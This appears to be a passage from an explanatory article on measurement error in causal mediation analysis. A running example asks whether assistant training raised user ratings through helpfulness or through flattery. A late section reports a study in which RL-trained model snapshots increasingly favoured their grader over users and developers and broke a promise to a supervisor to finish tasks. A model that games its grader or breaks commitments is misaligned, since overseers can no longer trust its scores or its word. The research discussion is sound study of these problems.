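| What the new training did | True indirect | True direct | Estimated indirect | Estimated direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made answers more helpful | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Made answers more helpful and more flattering | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Made answers more flattering only | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
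| Made answers less helpful and much more flattering | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.12 | 0.52 |

In the top two rows, error makes more of the training's effect look like flattery than really was. In the bottom row, it understates both the loss of helpfulness and the flattery that masked it. So a company can't assume that a noisy measure of the goal will overstate the problem rather than understate it.

The estimated direct effect can even have the wrong sign, as Hayes and Lunney (2025) point out in *Consequences of and Remedies for Unaccounted-for Random Measurement Error in Mediation Analysis*. Suppose the new training in the worked example also annoys users, so that c is −0.5. The estimate is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, and the company concludes that something other than helpfulness is pleasing its users. Noise in the ratings, by contrast, makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them.

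### Correcting for a known reliability

If the company knows ρ, it can correct the estimated indirect effect by dividing it by ρ. This gives 1.2 / 0.6 = 2, and subtracting 2 from the total effect leaves a direct effect of 0. Errors-in-variables regression, which Hayes and colleagues recommend, makes the same correction by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the grades (5/3 − 2/3 = 1) before calculating the slope, which is then 2 / 1 = 2.

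A wrong reliability gives a wrong correction. This is what the company would conclude from the same data under different assumptions:

| Assumed conditional reliability | Corrected indirect effect | Corrected direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.6 (true) | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 (no correction) | 1.20 | 0.80 |

Assuming a reliability that is 0.1 too low produces a spurious negative direct effect. The same error matters more when the measure is poor. If the true reliability were 0.2, assuming 0.1 would double the estimated indirect effect. Dividing by the reliability ρ also magnifies sampling error, so a correction for a very noisy measure may be right on average but too imprecise to use.

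But even a rough idea of the reliability can be informative. The uncorrected analysis attributes 60% of the total effect to helpfulness, so full mediation would require a conditional reliability of exactly 0.6. If the company were confident that its grades had a reliability of at least 0.8, the true share could be no more than 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%, and at least a quarter of the effect would have to bypass helpfulness.

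The reliability has to be the conditional one. Reliabilities in test manuals and articles usually pool all cases, and a pooled figure also counts the difference between versions as true variation. With equal numbers of answers from each version, helpfulness in the worked example has an overall variance of 1.25, so the pooled reliability is 1.25 / (1.25 + 2/3), or about 0.65. Dividing by that gives an indirect effect of 1.84 and leaves a spurious direct effect of 0.16. The gap widens as the action becomes more effective. If the training raised helpfulness by 3 units, the pooled reliability would be 0.83 although the experts were no more accurate. Hayes and Lunney give the conversion, where q is the correlation between the action and the measure:

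ρ = (pooled reliability − q²) / (1 − q²)

Here q² is about 0.13, and the formula returns 0.6.

It also matters which errors the reliability figure includes. If the company has a language model grade each answer twice and the two grades always match, the grades are perfectly repeatable but may still be biased toward long answers. Any such bias should count as noise here, but a repeatability figure counts it as signal. Hayes and colleagues say explicitly that their method deals with random error and leaves open whether a score measures what the researcher thinks it does.

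They reanalysed an experiment that resembles the company's trial. Researchers had randomly assigned 171 people to look at pictures of nature or of cities, and tested whether seeing nature made people feel more authentic by improving their mood. The mood scale had a reliability of 0.91. Correcting for measurement error increased the estimated indirect effect and reduced the direct effect, as the formulas predict, but didn't change which was statistically significant.

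### When confounding offsets the error or adds to it

The worked example assumed that nothing else affects both helpfulness and ratings. The first section showed that a confounder makes a regression on a perfectly measured G estimate b as b + r. With a noisy grade, the slope is

ρ(b + r)

Noise shrinks the estimate, and a positive r inflates it. Fritz, MacKinnon and Kenny (2014), in *When Two Wrongs Make a Right*, point out that the two biases can cancel exactly. In the example, this happens when r is 4/3, because 0.6 × (2 + 4/3) = 2, and the company would report the correct indirect effect of 2 despite both biases.

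Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation is likely whenever people with easy requests both get better answers and give more generous ratings. Fixing only one of the problems can then make the estimate worse. If the company in this example replaced its experts with perfect ones, or divided by the correct reliability, its estimate of the indirect effect would rise from 2 to 3.33. It would also report a direct effect of −1.33, and might look for something in the new version that puts users off.

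Confounding can also bias the estimate in the same direction as the error. Suppose people with hard requests get less helpful answers but are more grateful for any help. Then r is negative. If r is −0.5, the estimated indirect effect is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, and more than half of a fully mediated effect appears to bypass helpfulness.

Adjusting for the difficulty of each request would help, but only to the extent that the company can measure difficulty accurately. A noisy measure of a confounder removes only part of the confounding, for much the same reason that a noisy mediator captures only part of the indirect effect. Cole and Preacher (2014) warn that such problems become more serious and harder to deal with as researchers add variables to a model.

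### Yes-or-no goals and thumbs-up ratings

Some goals have only two values, so let G now be whether an answer solved the user's problem. Suppose the old version solves 50% of problems and the new one 70%, and users rate an answer 2 points higher if it solved their problem. The indirect effect is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. Experts correctly classify 90% of the answers that solved the problem and 80% of those that didn't.

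The experts record a success for 55% of the old answers and 69% of the new ones, so the measured improvement is 14 percentage points instead of 20. Among the old answers, 82% of the recorded successes and 11% of the recorded failures are actually successes, so the two groups' ratings differ by only 0.71 × 2 = 1.41 points. The estimated indirect effect is 0.14 × 1.41, or about 0.2. This is half the true effect, even though the experts are right 80 to 90% of the time, because misclassification shrinks the estimates of both links in the pathway, whereas noise in a continuous measure shrinks only the second.

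The overall factor of about one half is the squared correlation between the true and recorded values among the old answers, which is the counterpart of the conditional reliability. A squared correlation lies between 0 and 1, so with a two-valued goal, nondifferential error and no confounding, the estimated indirect effect is always too close to zero but has the right sign, even if users reward success more under one version than the other.

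*Misclassification of the mediator matters when estimating indirect effects* used simulations to compare misclassification of different variables. Errors in recording the action hardly changed the percentage of the effect that the mediator seemed to explain, but errors in recording the mediator quickly reduced it.

The guarantee about direction no longer holds when the goal has three levels. Suppose experts sort answers into low, medium and high help. Users rate medium-help answers highest, perhaps because the most thorough answers demand more effort, and rate the other two groups equally. A change in training that turns low-help answers into high-help ones then has no indirect effect on ratings. But if experts record some of the high-help answers as medium, the change will seem to produce more medium-help answers, and the analysis will find a positive indirect effect.

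Analysts usually model two-valued ratings, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down, with logistic regression, which measures effects in log-odds. Valeri (2012), in *Statistical Methods for Causal Mediation Analysis*, derived the approximate bias for this and related models with a continuous mediator. The estimated indirect effect is still too small. The estimated direct effect still gains part of the indirect effect, but a noisy grade also leaves more of the variation in ratings unexplained, which moves every log-odds coefficient towards zero. The estimated direct effect can therefore be too small as well. With a = 0.25, b = 2, c = 2 and the same noise as in the worked example, Valeri's formula gives an estimated indirect effect of about 0.24 instead of the true 0.5, and an estimated direct effect of about 1.77 instead of the true 2.

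Interactions can make the bias harder to predict. If helpfulness matters more to users under the new training, the analyst can allow the slope on the grade to differ between versions. In a trial with two versions and no background variables, each slope shrinks by a factor of ρ, and the direction of the bias is still known. Valeri's simulations included a background variable that affected the mediator. With a reliability of two thirds and no interaction, the estimated indirect effect was a third too small and the direct effect a third too large, as the linear formulas predict. With an interaction, the direct effect was about 60% too large, the indirect effect was about 5% too large, and even the total effect was 23% too large.

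In the running example, the background variable could be how easy the request is. The noisy grade misses part of an answer's helpfulness, and the ease of the request helps to predict the missing part. If helpfulness has a larger effect on ratings under the new version, ease will seem to have a larger effect too, so the regression needs a separate slope on ease for each version. The regressions in the simulation didn't include these separate slopes, and Valeri's formulas imply that adding them restores the simple shrinkage. A company that has run a randomised trial can check for this mistake by comparing average ratings under the two versions. That comparison gives the right total effect without any model, so a mediation analysis whose direct and indirect effects add up to a different total must be misspecified.

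Regression calibration was the most dependable of the several corrections Valeri compared. It replaces each grade with the best prediction of helpfulness from the grade, the version and the background variables. In the earlier comparison of two answers with a grade of 1, the old answer would get 0.6 and the new one 1, so they would no longer count as equally helpful in the regression. In the simulation with an interaction, the correction brought the estimates of all three effects to within 1% of the truth. When the outcome was yes-or-no, the estimated direct effect was still about 16% too large.

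Regression calibration needs the variance of the noise, which researchers often don't know. Valeri dealt with this by trying several values in a study of lung cancer with 1,836 patients and 1,452 controls. Certain genetic variants raise the risk of lung cancer, and the question was how much of that effect comes from making people smoke more. Participants reported how many cigarettes they smoked a day. Without correction, smoking accounted for about 2% of the effect of one variant. Assumed reliabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 raised the figure to 6%, 10% and 16%. The estimate therefore depended heavily on the assumed reliability, but most of the effect bypassed the number of cigarettes at every value tried, at least if the errors in people's reports were random.

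### Why more data does not help

Gastonguay, Keele and Churchill (2023) studied this problem in genetics in *The trouble with triples*. Researchers in that field ask whether a genetic variant changes the amount of one molecule by changing the amount of another. The paper found that when the true mediator carries the whole effect, any independent error in measuring it makes the data look like partial mediation.

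Their argument uses correlations. In the notation of the running example, if the whole effect runs through the goal, then

corr(A, P) = corr(A, G) × corr(G, P)

Replacing G with M1 multiplies both correlations on the right by the correlation between G and M1. The right-hand side is then multiplied by the square of that correlation while the left-hand side stays the same, so the equation fails unless the measurement is perfect. Noise in A or P weakens both sides equally, so it does not affect whether the equation holds. In the worked example, if the other influences on ratings have a variance of 1, the right-hand side falls from 0.41 to 0.27 while the left-hand side stays at 0.41.

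A model of partial mediation has a free parameter for each of the three correlations, so it can fit any values they take. Full mediation with measurement error and partial mediation without it therefore fit the data equally well, and no statistical test on the three variables can distinguish them.

The same reasoning applies to other causal structures, but the error that matters is in whichever variable is in the middle. If the action affects the goal and the proxy separately, the action is in the middle. Gastonguay and colleagues allowed for errors in recording the action, which can make an indirect effect appear where there is none. A company that assigns the versions itself knows which user got which, so it avoids this mistake. If helpfulness has no effect on ratings and there is no confounding, a noisy grade will still show an indirect effect of zero.

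To see how often the wrong structure wins in practice, Gastonguay and colleagues simulated 100,000 data sets for each of three structures:

- full mediation
- separate effects of the action on the two other variables
- a reversed chain, in which the supposed outcome affects the supposed mediator

They added error to all three variables. Both the causal correlations and the correlations between true and measured values averaged 0.8 and mostly fell between 0.5 and 1. They then gave the data to a program that assumes there is no error and picks the most probable structure.

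With 200 cases and only these three structures to choose from, the program was right about 62% of the time. When it could also choose partial mediation and some simpler structures, it was right about 41% of the time and chose partial mediation about 38% of the time, although partial mediation was never the true structure. With 5,000 cases, it chose partial mediation up to 88% of the time, and it identified full mediation in only a quarter of the data sets even when the true and measured mediators correlated at 0.95.

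A larger sample reduces the uncertainty around an estimate but doesn't change the value it approaches, which in the worked example is a direct effect of 0.8. In a trial with 50 answers, 0.8 is about 1.6 standard errors from zero, and a cautious analyst might attribute it to chance. With 5,000 answers, it is about 16 standard errors from zero, and the analyst will wrongly be almost certain that part of the effect bypasses helpfulness.

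Gastonguay and colleagues found signs of the same problem in two populations of laboratory mice. They looked at genes where a nearby genetic variant was associated with both the protein and the transcript, the RNA copy from which cells make the protein. They expected the transcript to carry the variant's effect to the protein in most of these cases, but the program chose full mediation for only 16% of the genes in one population and 5% in the other. It chose partial mediation for 46% and 35%. Some of the partial mediation may be real, but the researchers suspect that much of it comes from errors in measuring the transcripts.

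Limited to the three basic structures, the program selected the reversed chain for 29% of the genes in the first population and 42% in the second. They attribute the difference to better protein measurements in the second study. Measuring the outcome more precisely made the results worse because the transcripts were still noisy. The running example has the same imbalance, since the company records ratings exactly and helpfulness badly. Given three variables and these three structures, the program always leaves out the arrow between the two most weakly correlated variables. With helpfulness itself, the weakest correlation in the worked example is between training and ratings (0.41), so the program would correctly select full mediation. With the noisy grade, the weakest is between training and the grade (0.36), so the program would select the reversed chain, in which the new training raises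 ratings and higher ratings make answers more helpful.

Error can also favour the wrong mediator when there are several candidates. For one mouse protein, the program put the probability of full mediation by a protein called NAXD at 98%. But another candidate, TUBGCP3, is a more plausible mediator, because it is affected by the same stretch of DNA and is known to form a complex with the first protein. Gastonguay and colleagues regard it as common for the analysis to favour an abundant protein that the genetic variant strongly affects. A company that compares helpfulness, speed and tone as explanations for its ratings could likewise choose the one it measures best.

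They caught the mistake only because they knew some of the biology. *Robust Estimation of Pure/Natural Direct Effects with Mediator Measurement Error* (Tchetgen Tchetgen and Lin, 2012) proposes an estimator of the direct effect that needs neither repeated measurements nor a sample in which the true mediator is known. Since the reliability can't be calculated from the three correlations, any such method needs further assumptions or variables. Gastonguay and colleagues suggest repeating the measurements to estimate the error directly. The company could have a second expert grade the same answers without seeing the first grade, which helps to the extent that the two experts make different mistakes.

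## When the action changes the measurement itself

A second expert's grade is little help if both experts fall for the same thing. Suppose the new training makes answers more polished, and experts tend to mistake polish for help. They will grade the new answers too generously, and a second expert will repeat the mistake. This is differential error: error in a measure that depends on the action, or on the proxy, even when the goal is held fixed. It adds an arrow to the graph, from A to M1:

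A → G, with G → M1 and G → P

A → P

A → M1

The equation for the grade becomes

M1 = G + dA + e

where d is the number of points that the new training adds to the average grade of equally helpful answers.

Measurement invariance, which Milli and colleagues had to assume for Twitter's notifications, requires d to be zero and the loading and the spread of the errors to be the same under both versions. The loading could change if, for example, clearer answers were easier to judge, so that grades responded more strongly to real differences in helpfulness. *Causal Parameter Moderation* (2026) points out that a treatment can affect every part of a measurement model, not just the average of the construct. But a shift in the average error alone is enough to mislead the company.

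### How a false pathway appears

The company multiplies the training's effect on the grade by the slope of ratings on grades among answers from the same version. The extra points don't change the slope, because they raise the grades of all the new answers equally. They do raise the measured effect on the grade from a to a + d. With a conditional reliability of ρ and no confounding, the large-sample results are

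estimated indirect effect = ρb(a + d)

estimated direct effect = c + (1 − ρ)ab − ρbd

Random error only shrinks a true indirect effect, so if training has no effect on helpfulness (a = 0), the estimated indirect effect is still zero. With differential error, the estimate in that case is ρbd, which can be nonzero.

Errors that depend on the proxy can do the same. Suppose experts see each user's rating before they grade, and every extra point of rating adds half a point to the grade. Suppose also that the new training raises ratings by 2 points through flattery alone, and that helpfulness has no effect on ratings. If helpfulness and the other influences on ratings each have a variance of 1, and the noise in the grades has a variance of 2/3 as before, the company will report an indirect effect of about 0.26 when the true effect is zero.

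Yes-or-no goals have the same problem. Suppose both versions solve 50% of users' problems, and experts recognise 90% of the successes. They wrongly accept 20% of the old version's failures but 40% of the new version's, because the new failures read better. The experts will then record a success rate of 55% for the old version and 65% for the new one, a false improvement of 10 percentage points. Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2024) note in *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator* that differential misclassification can bias estimated direct effects in unintuitive ways.

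Wen and colleagues found that training raised people's approval with little gain in correctness. This is a real case of an action changing the measurement, because it could only happen if people's mistakes had changed. A company that used those people's judgements to measure correctness would have credited the training with an improvement that hardly existed.

### Two worlds with the same data

With one measure of the goal, the company can't find out from its data whether this has happened. Consider two possible worlds. In world one, the new training raises helpfulness by 1 and has no other effect:

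G = A + u

M1 = G + e

P = 2G + v

In world two, the training leaves helpfulness alone, but it adds polish, which is worth 1 point to experts and 2 points to users:

G = u

M1 = G + A + e

P = 2G + 2A + v

Substituting the first line of each world into the other two gives the same result in both:

M1 = A + u + e

P = 2A + 2u + v

Let the variances of u, e and v be 1, 2/3 and 1, as in the earlier worked example. In both worlds, the average grade rises from 0 to 1 and the average rating from 0 to 2. Among answers from the same version, grades have a variance of 5/3, ratings have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 2. If the errors are normal, these numbers determine the joint distribution of A, M1 and P, so it is the same in both worlds. The substitution shows that this also holds for non-normal errors, provided their distributions are the same in both worlds.

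Every analysis of these three variables must therefore give the same answer in both worlds. The regressions estimate an indirect effect of 1.2 points through helpfulness and a direct effect of 0.8. The true indirect and direct effects are 2 and 0 in world one, and 0 and 2 in world two. Correcting for random error doesn't help the company tell which world it is in. The conditional reliability is 0.6 in both, so dividing the estimated indirect effect by it gives 2 either way, which is correct only in world one.

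Many other scenarios fit equally well. The table uses the four kinds of training from the first section, with b = 0.8 and a reliability of 0.6, and adds a different amount of grading error to each.

| What the new training did | Effect on helpfulness, a | Points added to grades, d | True indirect | True direct | Estimated indirect | Estimated direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made answers more helpful | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
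| Made answers more helpful and more flattering | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Made answers more flattering only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Made answers less helpful and much more flattering | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

### What outside knowledge would separate them

To tell the worlds apart, the company has to learn something about how its experts grade. It could have an editor rewrite a set of old answers in the style of the new version without changing their substance, then ask experts to grade both versions. If the rewritten answers score 1 point higher, d is 1 and the company is in world two. But an editor who improves the style may also make the answers more helpful.

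On tasks that have an answer key, the company could compare the grades that experts give to equally correct answers from the two versions, although experts may make different mistakes on tasks without a key.

Another source of information is a measure that the bias doesn't affect. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) discusses records of disaster losses, which depend on both the true damage and how well each county collects its data. Sensor readings depend on the damage but not on the county's reporting. The method estimates the underlying conditions from measures like these, then looks for systematic differences in reported losses between places with similar conditions. The company's equivalent might be a task record that polish can't influence, since it would show no improvement in world two. Somebody still has to know that the sensors or the task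 record are free of the bias.

For yes-or-no goals, Hochstedler Webb and Wells propose estimating the error rates from recorded variables related to the mistakes, which might include how long an expert spent on each answer. Their method needs no answer key, but it does need a correct model of how those variables affect the mistakes and a measure that does better than chance.

Even a rough limit on d would be useful. In the two-worlds example, the indirect effect after correction for random error is 2(1 − d). If the company were sure that polish added between 0 and a quarter of a point to the grades, it could conclude that at least 1.5 of the 2 points came through helpfulness.

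### The exclusion restriction

*Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (Fu and Green, 2025) formally states the assumption needed to estimate how much a randomised treatment changes a latent outcome, meaning a construct such as political attitudes (*a* in the running example). The treatment must be independent of the measurement errors. Following Stoetzer and colleagues, Fu and Green call this an exclusion restriction, because it requires the treatment to affect the measures only through the construct. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because experts may like the new version's style even when users are assigned to it at random.

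Fu and Green reanalyse an experiment in which canvassers went door to door to talk about undocumented immigrants. Someone who remembered a friendly canvasser might later give the answers the canvasser seemed to want, without changing their mind. The original researchers guarded against this by surveying people without revealing any connection to the visit. With an adjustment for earlier attitudes, the full conversation moved the construct by 0.43 units (standard error 0.10) and a shortened version by 0.09 (standard error 0.10).

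They also tested whether the measures worked the same way in all three groups by comparing loadings and error variances, and the result was inconclusive (p = 0.171). In world two, the loadings and error variances are the same under the old and new training and only the average error differs, so the company could pass such a test and still be wrong about helpfulness.

The paper's other advice on design mainly concerns random error. Suppose researchers have 500 participants, one measure and $5,000 left to spend. Another measure costs $1,000 and another participant costs $10. If the measures have a reliability of 0.75, the best use of the money is to add one measure and 400 participants. If the reliability is only 0.4, the best use is to add two measures and 300 participants, because averaging removes more error when there is more of it. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the measures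 share, such as higher scores for polish, so Fu and Green recommend measuring the construct in different ways.

They set the scale by fixing one measure's loading at 1 instead of dividing by a standard deviation. In world one, the training raises the average grade by 1 point, or 0.77 standard deviations of the old answers' grades. A second company with more careless experts, whose noise has a variance of 3, would also find a rise of 1 point but would report it as 0.5 standard deviations. In standard deviations, the two trainings would seem to differ, although they did the same amount of good.

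The exclusion restriction matters for the other loadings too. Fu and Green show that the treatment can serve as an instrument for estimating them, because the ratio of its effects on two measures equals the ratio of their loadings. Suppose the task record has a loading of 0.5 and the new training raises helpfulness by 0.5. The record rises by 0.25 and the grade by 0.5, which gives the correct ratio of 0.5. If polish adds another 0.5 to the grade, the ratio falls to 0.25, and the company will conclude that the task record is half as sensitive to helpfulness as it is.

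*Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects on Latent Outcomes* (Fu and Green, 2026) extends the approach to measures that are related to the construct by an unknown curve. The method converts each measure to the scale of a benchmark that different studies share. Fu and Green simulated pairs of studies with the same true effect, about 0.8, but partly different measures. When they summarised the measures by their first principal component, a common way of building an index, the average gap between the two estimates was 0.256. Their method reduced it to 0.004. The result is an effect on the construct itself only if the benchmark is right on average at every level of the construct, and grades that reward polish fail this condition.

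The measurement model can also depend on the treatment. *Causal Inference for Latent Outcomes Learned with Factor Models* (Landy, Zorzetto and colleagues, 2025) likewise assumes that treatment affects the data only through the latent outcome. In its main application, a factor model sorts the mutations in a tumour into "signatures", the patterns left by different mutational processes. Researchers usually fit such a model to all patients together, so the treated patients' data influence the estimated signatures and therefore the untreated patients' scores. In simulations with 100 patients, Landy and colleagues raised the treated share from 20% to 80%. Although nothing had changed about the patients who remained untreated, the signature assigned to about 6.5% of such a patient's mutations typically changed.

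To reduce this problem, they estimate the signatures from untreated data, after filling in what the treated patients' data would probably have looked like without treatment. The method cut the problem by at least half in the simulations, but it will miss a signature that appears only under treatment. They also scale each signature to sum to 1, so that an effect can be read as a number of mutations. A company that builds a helpfulness score from several indicators could likewise set the weights using only old answers. Otherwise, if the new training greatly increased polish, polish could become part of the helpfulness score. Setting the weights this way wouldn't correct the grades, so it wouldn't distinguish the two worlds.

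### When patients change their own scale

In medicine, the person who received the treatment often provides the measurement. A response shift is a change in how people use a self-report scale. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* traces the term to a study by Howard and colleagues in which communication training changed participants' standards for judging their own dogmatism. It also describes a person who rated their chronic pain at 7 out of 10, then had a kidney stone that hurt more, and afterwards rated the same chronic pain at 5.

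*How peoples' ratings of dental implant treatment change over time?* estimated the size of such a shift in 98 patients. They completed a questionnaire about how their mouth and teeth affected their lives, on which lower scores are better. The average fell from 36.4 before treatment to 12.7 afterwards, an improvement of 23.7 points. After treatment, the patients also rated how they had been beforehand, a method called a then-test. This retrospective rating averaged 32.4, which was 4.0 points better than their original rating. Applying the later standard to both dates gives an improvement of 19.7 points, so about a sixth of the observed change came from the change of standard.

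The adjustment depends on patients' memory. They may have forgotten how bad things were, in which case the original 23.7 could be closer to the truth. The study also compared the same people before and after treatment, so it can't show that treatment caused the shift.

In a randomised trial, a shift that is equally large in both groups cancels out when researchers compare them, but a shift that differs between groups biases the comparison. *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* found a shift of the second kind in a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia. Answers about difficulty staying asleep showed a change of standard only among treated patients, but correcting for it reduced the estimated benefit only slightly.

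The bias can also make a treatment look worse than it is. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes a trial with 155 patients in which a change of standard made patients' depression after treatment look more severe than it was. The shift was larger after psychotherapy than after medication, so a simple comparison of scores would have understated the benefit of psychotherapy relative to medication. Similarly, people who get used to a better assistant may start to expect more of it and rate equally helpful answers lower.

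### Why selecting for a score makes the problem worse

A company usually tries many changes in training and keeps the ones that raise the grade. Suppose the changes' effects on helpfulness (a) and on the experts' errors (d) both average zero, vary equally and are unrelated. The trials measure only the sum, a + d. Among changes that raise the grade by 0.3, the average gain in helpfulness is 0.15, and the other 0.15 is error. If the effects on error have twice the standard deviation and both kinds of effect are normally distributed, the average gain in helpfulness is only 0.06. Larger trials wouldn't separate helpfulness from error, because the changes really do raise the grade by 0.3.

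If the company selects on users' ratings instead, the expert grades will become less accurate to the extent that experts share users' weaknesses. Changes that raise users' ratings by adding polish will also raise the expert grades.

Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection many times within a single training run, often using an automated grader's score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether such training makes a model more inclined to do what its grader rewards when that conflicts with what other people want. They used four snapshots from one run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training.

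The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one coding style and users who preferred the opposite, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were swapped. If the copies' code differed in the direction of the grader's preference, the model was giving the grader more weight than the users. In preliminary tests, describing only the grader's preference had not worked because models inferred that other people wanted the same thing.

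Højmark and colleagues repeated this for three style choices and for other pairs of authorities, including OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader grew from early to late in the run. Preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the tendency grew only because later snapshots absorbed the documents better. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results on the other two were mixed.

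In a further experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents stated that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed this. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time after the first set and 9% after the second, compared with 40% and 24% for the early snapshot.

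These results are evidence that reinforcement learning can produce differential error in the score it optimises. A model that follows the grader wherever the grader and the developers disagree will get higher scores for behaviour that the developers didn't want. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and it compares the grader's influence with that of only a few named alternatives. The experiments created the disagreements artificially, so they don't show how often real graders reward the wrong thing.

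These results tell us much less about measures not used in training, such as the company's expert grades. The documents described the grader that scores a model's outputs during training, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare an independent measure's errors between early and late snapshots. A model might learn habits that exploit only its training grader and leave the experts' errors unchanged, or it might learn to sound confident, which could sway the experts too. The company would also be selecting on the expert grades if it used them to decide which version to keep.

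## Estimating the effect through the goal from several imperfect measures

The company knows each answer's training version (A), expert grade (M1) and user rating (P), but not how much of the variation in grades is noise. These data aren't enough to estimate the effect through helpfulness, because the linear model has six unknowns and the data provide only five numbers. The unknowns are the effects a, b and c, and the variances of helpfulness, of the noise in the grades and of the other influences on ratings. Two of the five numbers are the differences between the versions in average grade and average rating. The other three are the variance of grades, the variance of ratings and the covariance between them, all among answers from the same version.

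The task record (M2) adds two unknowns, its loading and its noise variance. It also adds four numbers: the difference in its average between versions, its variance, and its covariances with grades and with ratings. The company now has nine numbers for eight unknowns.

To see how this helps, return to the worked example with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0, and let

M2 = 0.5G + e2

where the noise e2 is unrelated to everything else. Among answers from the same version, the covariances are 0.5 between grade and record, 2 between grade and rating, and 1 between record and rating. The company can then find the effects in three steps.

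1. It divides the covariance of record and rating by the covariance of grade and record, which gives b = 1 / 0.5 = 2. Both covariances contain the record's loading and the variance of helpfulness, so these cancel.
2. It compares average grades. They are 1 point higher under the new training, so a = 1.
3. It subtracts the indirect effect from the total effect of 2, which gives c = 2 − (1 × 2) = 0.

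This is the right answer, and the company didn't need to know the reliability of its grades. It can also calculate that reliability from the three indicators. The variance of helpfulness is 0.5 × 2 / 1 = 1, and dividing this by the grades' variance of 5/3 gives 0.6. The steps don't use the rise in the average task record, so the company can use it to check the model.

### When the errors are related

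The calculation assumes that the errors in the grade, the record and the rating are unrelated, that nothing else affects both helpfulness and ratings, and that the training changes the grade only through helpfulness. The table shows what the company would conclude if one of these assumptions failed. The true indirect effect is 2 and the true direct effect is 0 in every row.

| What goes wrong | Estimate of b | Estimate of a | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
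|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grade and rating share an error (covariance 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Record and rating share an error (covariance 0.5) | 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Grade and record share an error (covariance 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Something else raises both helpfulness and ratings (r = 0.5) | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Polish adds 0.5 to the grades of all new answers | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | −1 |

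For the second row, suppose experts and users both like long answers, and that length is unrelated to helpfulness and is the same under both versions. Their shared preference raises the covariance between grade and rating from 2 to 2.5, but the estimate of b is still 2 because the first step doesn't use that covariance. A company with no task record would have done worse, reporting an indirect effect of 2.5 even if it knew that the reliability of its grades was 0.6 and corrected for it.

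The shared taste still distorts the loadings, so the record's loading comes out at 1 / 2.5 = 0.4 instead of 0.5. Measuring the improvement in helpfulness with the record instead of the grade would then give 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, and an indirect effect of 2.5. Software that fits all nine numbers at once has to compromise between these conflicting results, so its estimate of b may move a little.

A shared error is more serious when it involves the record. If the company fills in the record by asking users whether their task succeeded, a user in a good mood may both report success and give a high rating, with the result shown in the third row. If experts see the record before they grade, the result is similar to the fourth row, where half of an effect fully mediated by helpfulness appears to bypass it.

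With confounding, a model can have as many numbers as unknowns and still leave some unknowns undetermined. Adding r to the model gives nine unknowns for nine numbers, but the covariances determine only the sum b + r, and the total effect can't separate the two because c is also unknown.

### An exception that needs only one measure

In special circumstances, the company could manage without the task record. *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding* (Fulcher, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2018) uses the fact that an action may change the mediator's variance as well as its average. Suppose the new training makes answers less consistent, raising the variance of helpfulness from 1 to 2. The variance of the grades then rises by 1, from 5/3 to 8/3, and their covariance with ratings rises by 2, from 2 to 4. Dividing the second increase by the first gives b = 2. Noise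 and confounding contribute the same amount under both versions, so they cancel in the subtraction.

In simulations with confounding and a noisy mediator, the true indirect effect was 1. Ordinary regression estimated 0.45 on average, and this method estimated 1.05. This method's estimates were less precise, with a standard deviation of about 0.30 with 1,000 cases, compared with 0.06 for regression. The method also requires helpfulness to have the same effect on ratings under both versions, and the noise to have the same variance. If the new answers were harder to grade and the noise variance also rose by 1, the company would calculate b as 2 / 2 = 1. It couldn't detect this error from the grades alone, because it would see only that their variance had risen by 2.

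### Why a helpfulness score is not a substitute

Researchers usually estimate all the unknowns together with a structural equation model, which consists of the equations for G, P, M1 and M2. Software searches for the values of the unknowns that best reproduce the averages, variances and covariances in the data. Helpfulness is a latent variable in the model, and fitting the model doesn't require estimating how helpful any particular answer was.

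A common shortcut is to combine the measures into a score for each answer and treat the score as if it were helpfulness. Fu and Green point out that this lets analysts use familiar regression methods, but that the usual standard errors don't account for uncertainty about how to weight the measures. In a mediation analysis, the noise remaining in the score is a further problem.

Suppose the task record's noise has a variance of 1/6. Doubling the record puts it on the same scale as the grade and makes it equally noisy, so the best score is the average of the two. Its conditional reliability is 0.75, compared with 0.6 for the grade alone. A regression on this score gives an indirect effect of 1.5 and a direct effect of 0.5. Adding the grade and the unscaled record gives 1.46 and 0.54, and entering the two measures as separate predictors gives 1.5 and 0.5 again. The second measure reduces the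 error in each case, but the company still concludes that about a quarter of the effect bypasses helpfulness. The structural equation model, fitted to the same data, gives an indirect effect of 2 and a direct effect of 0.

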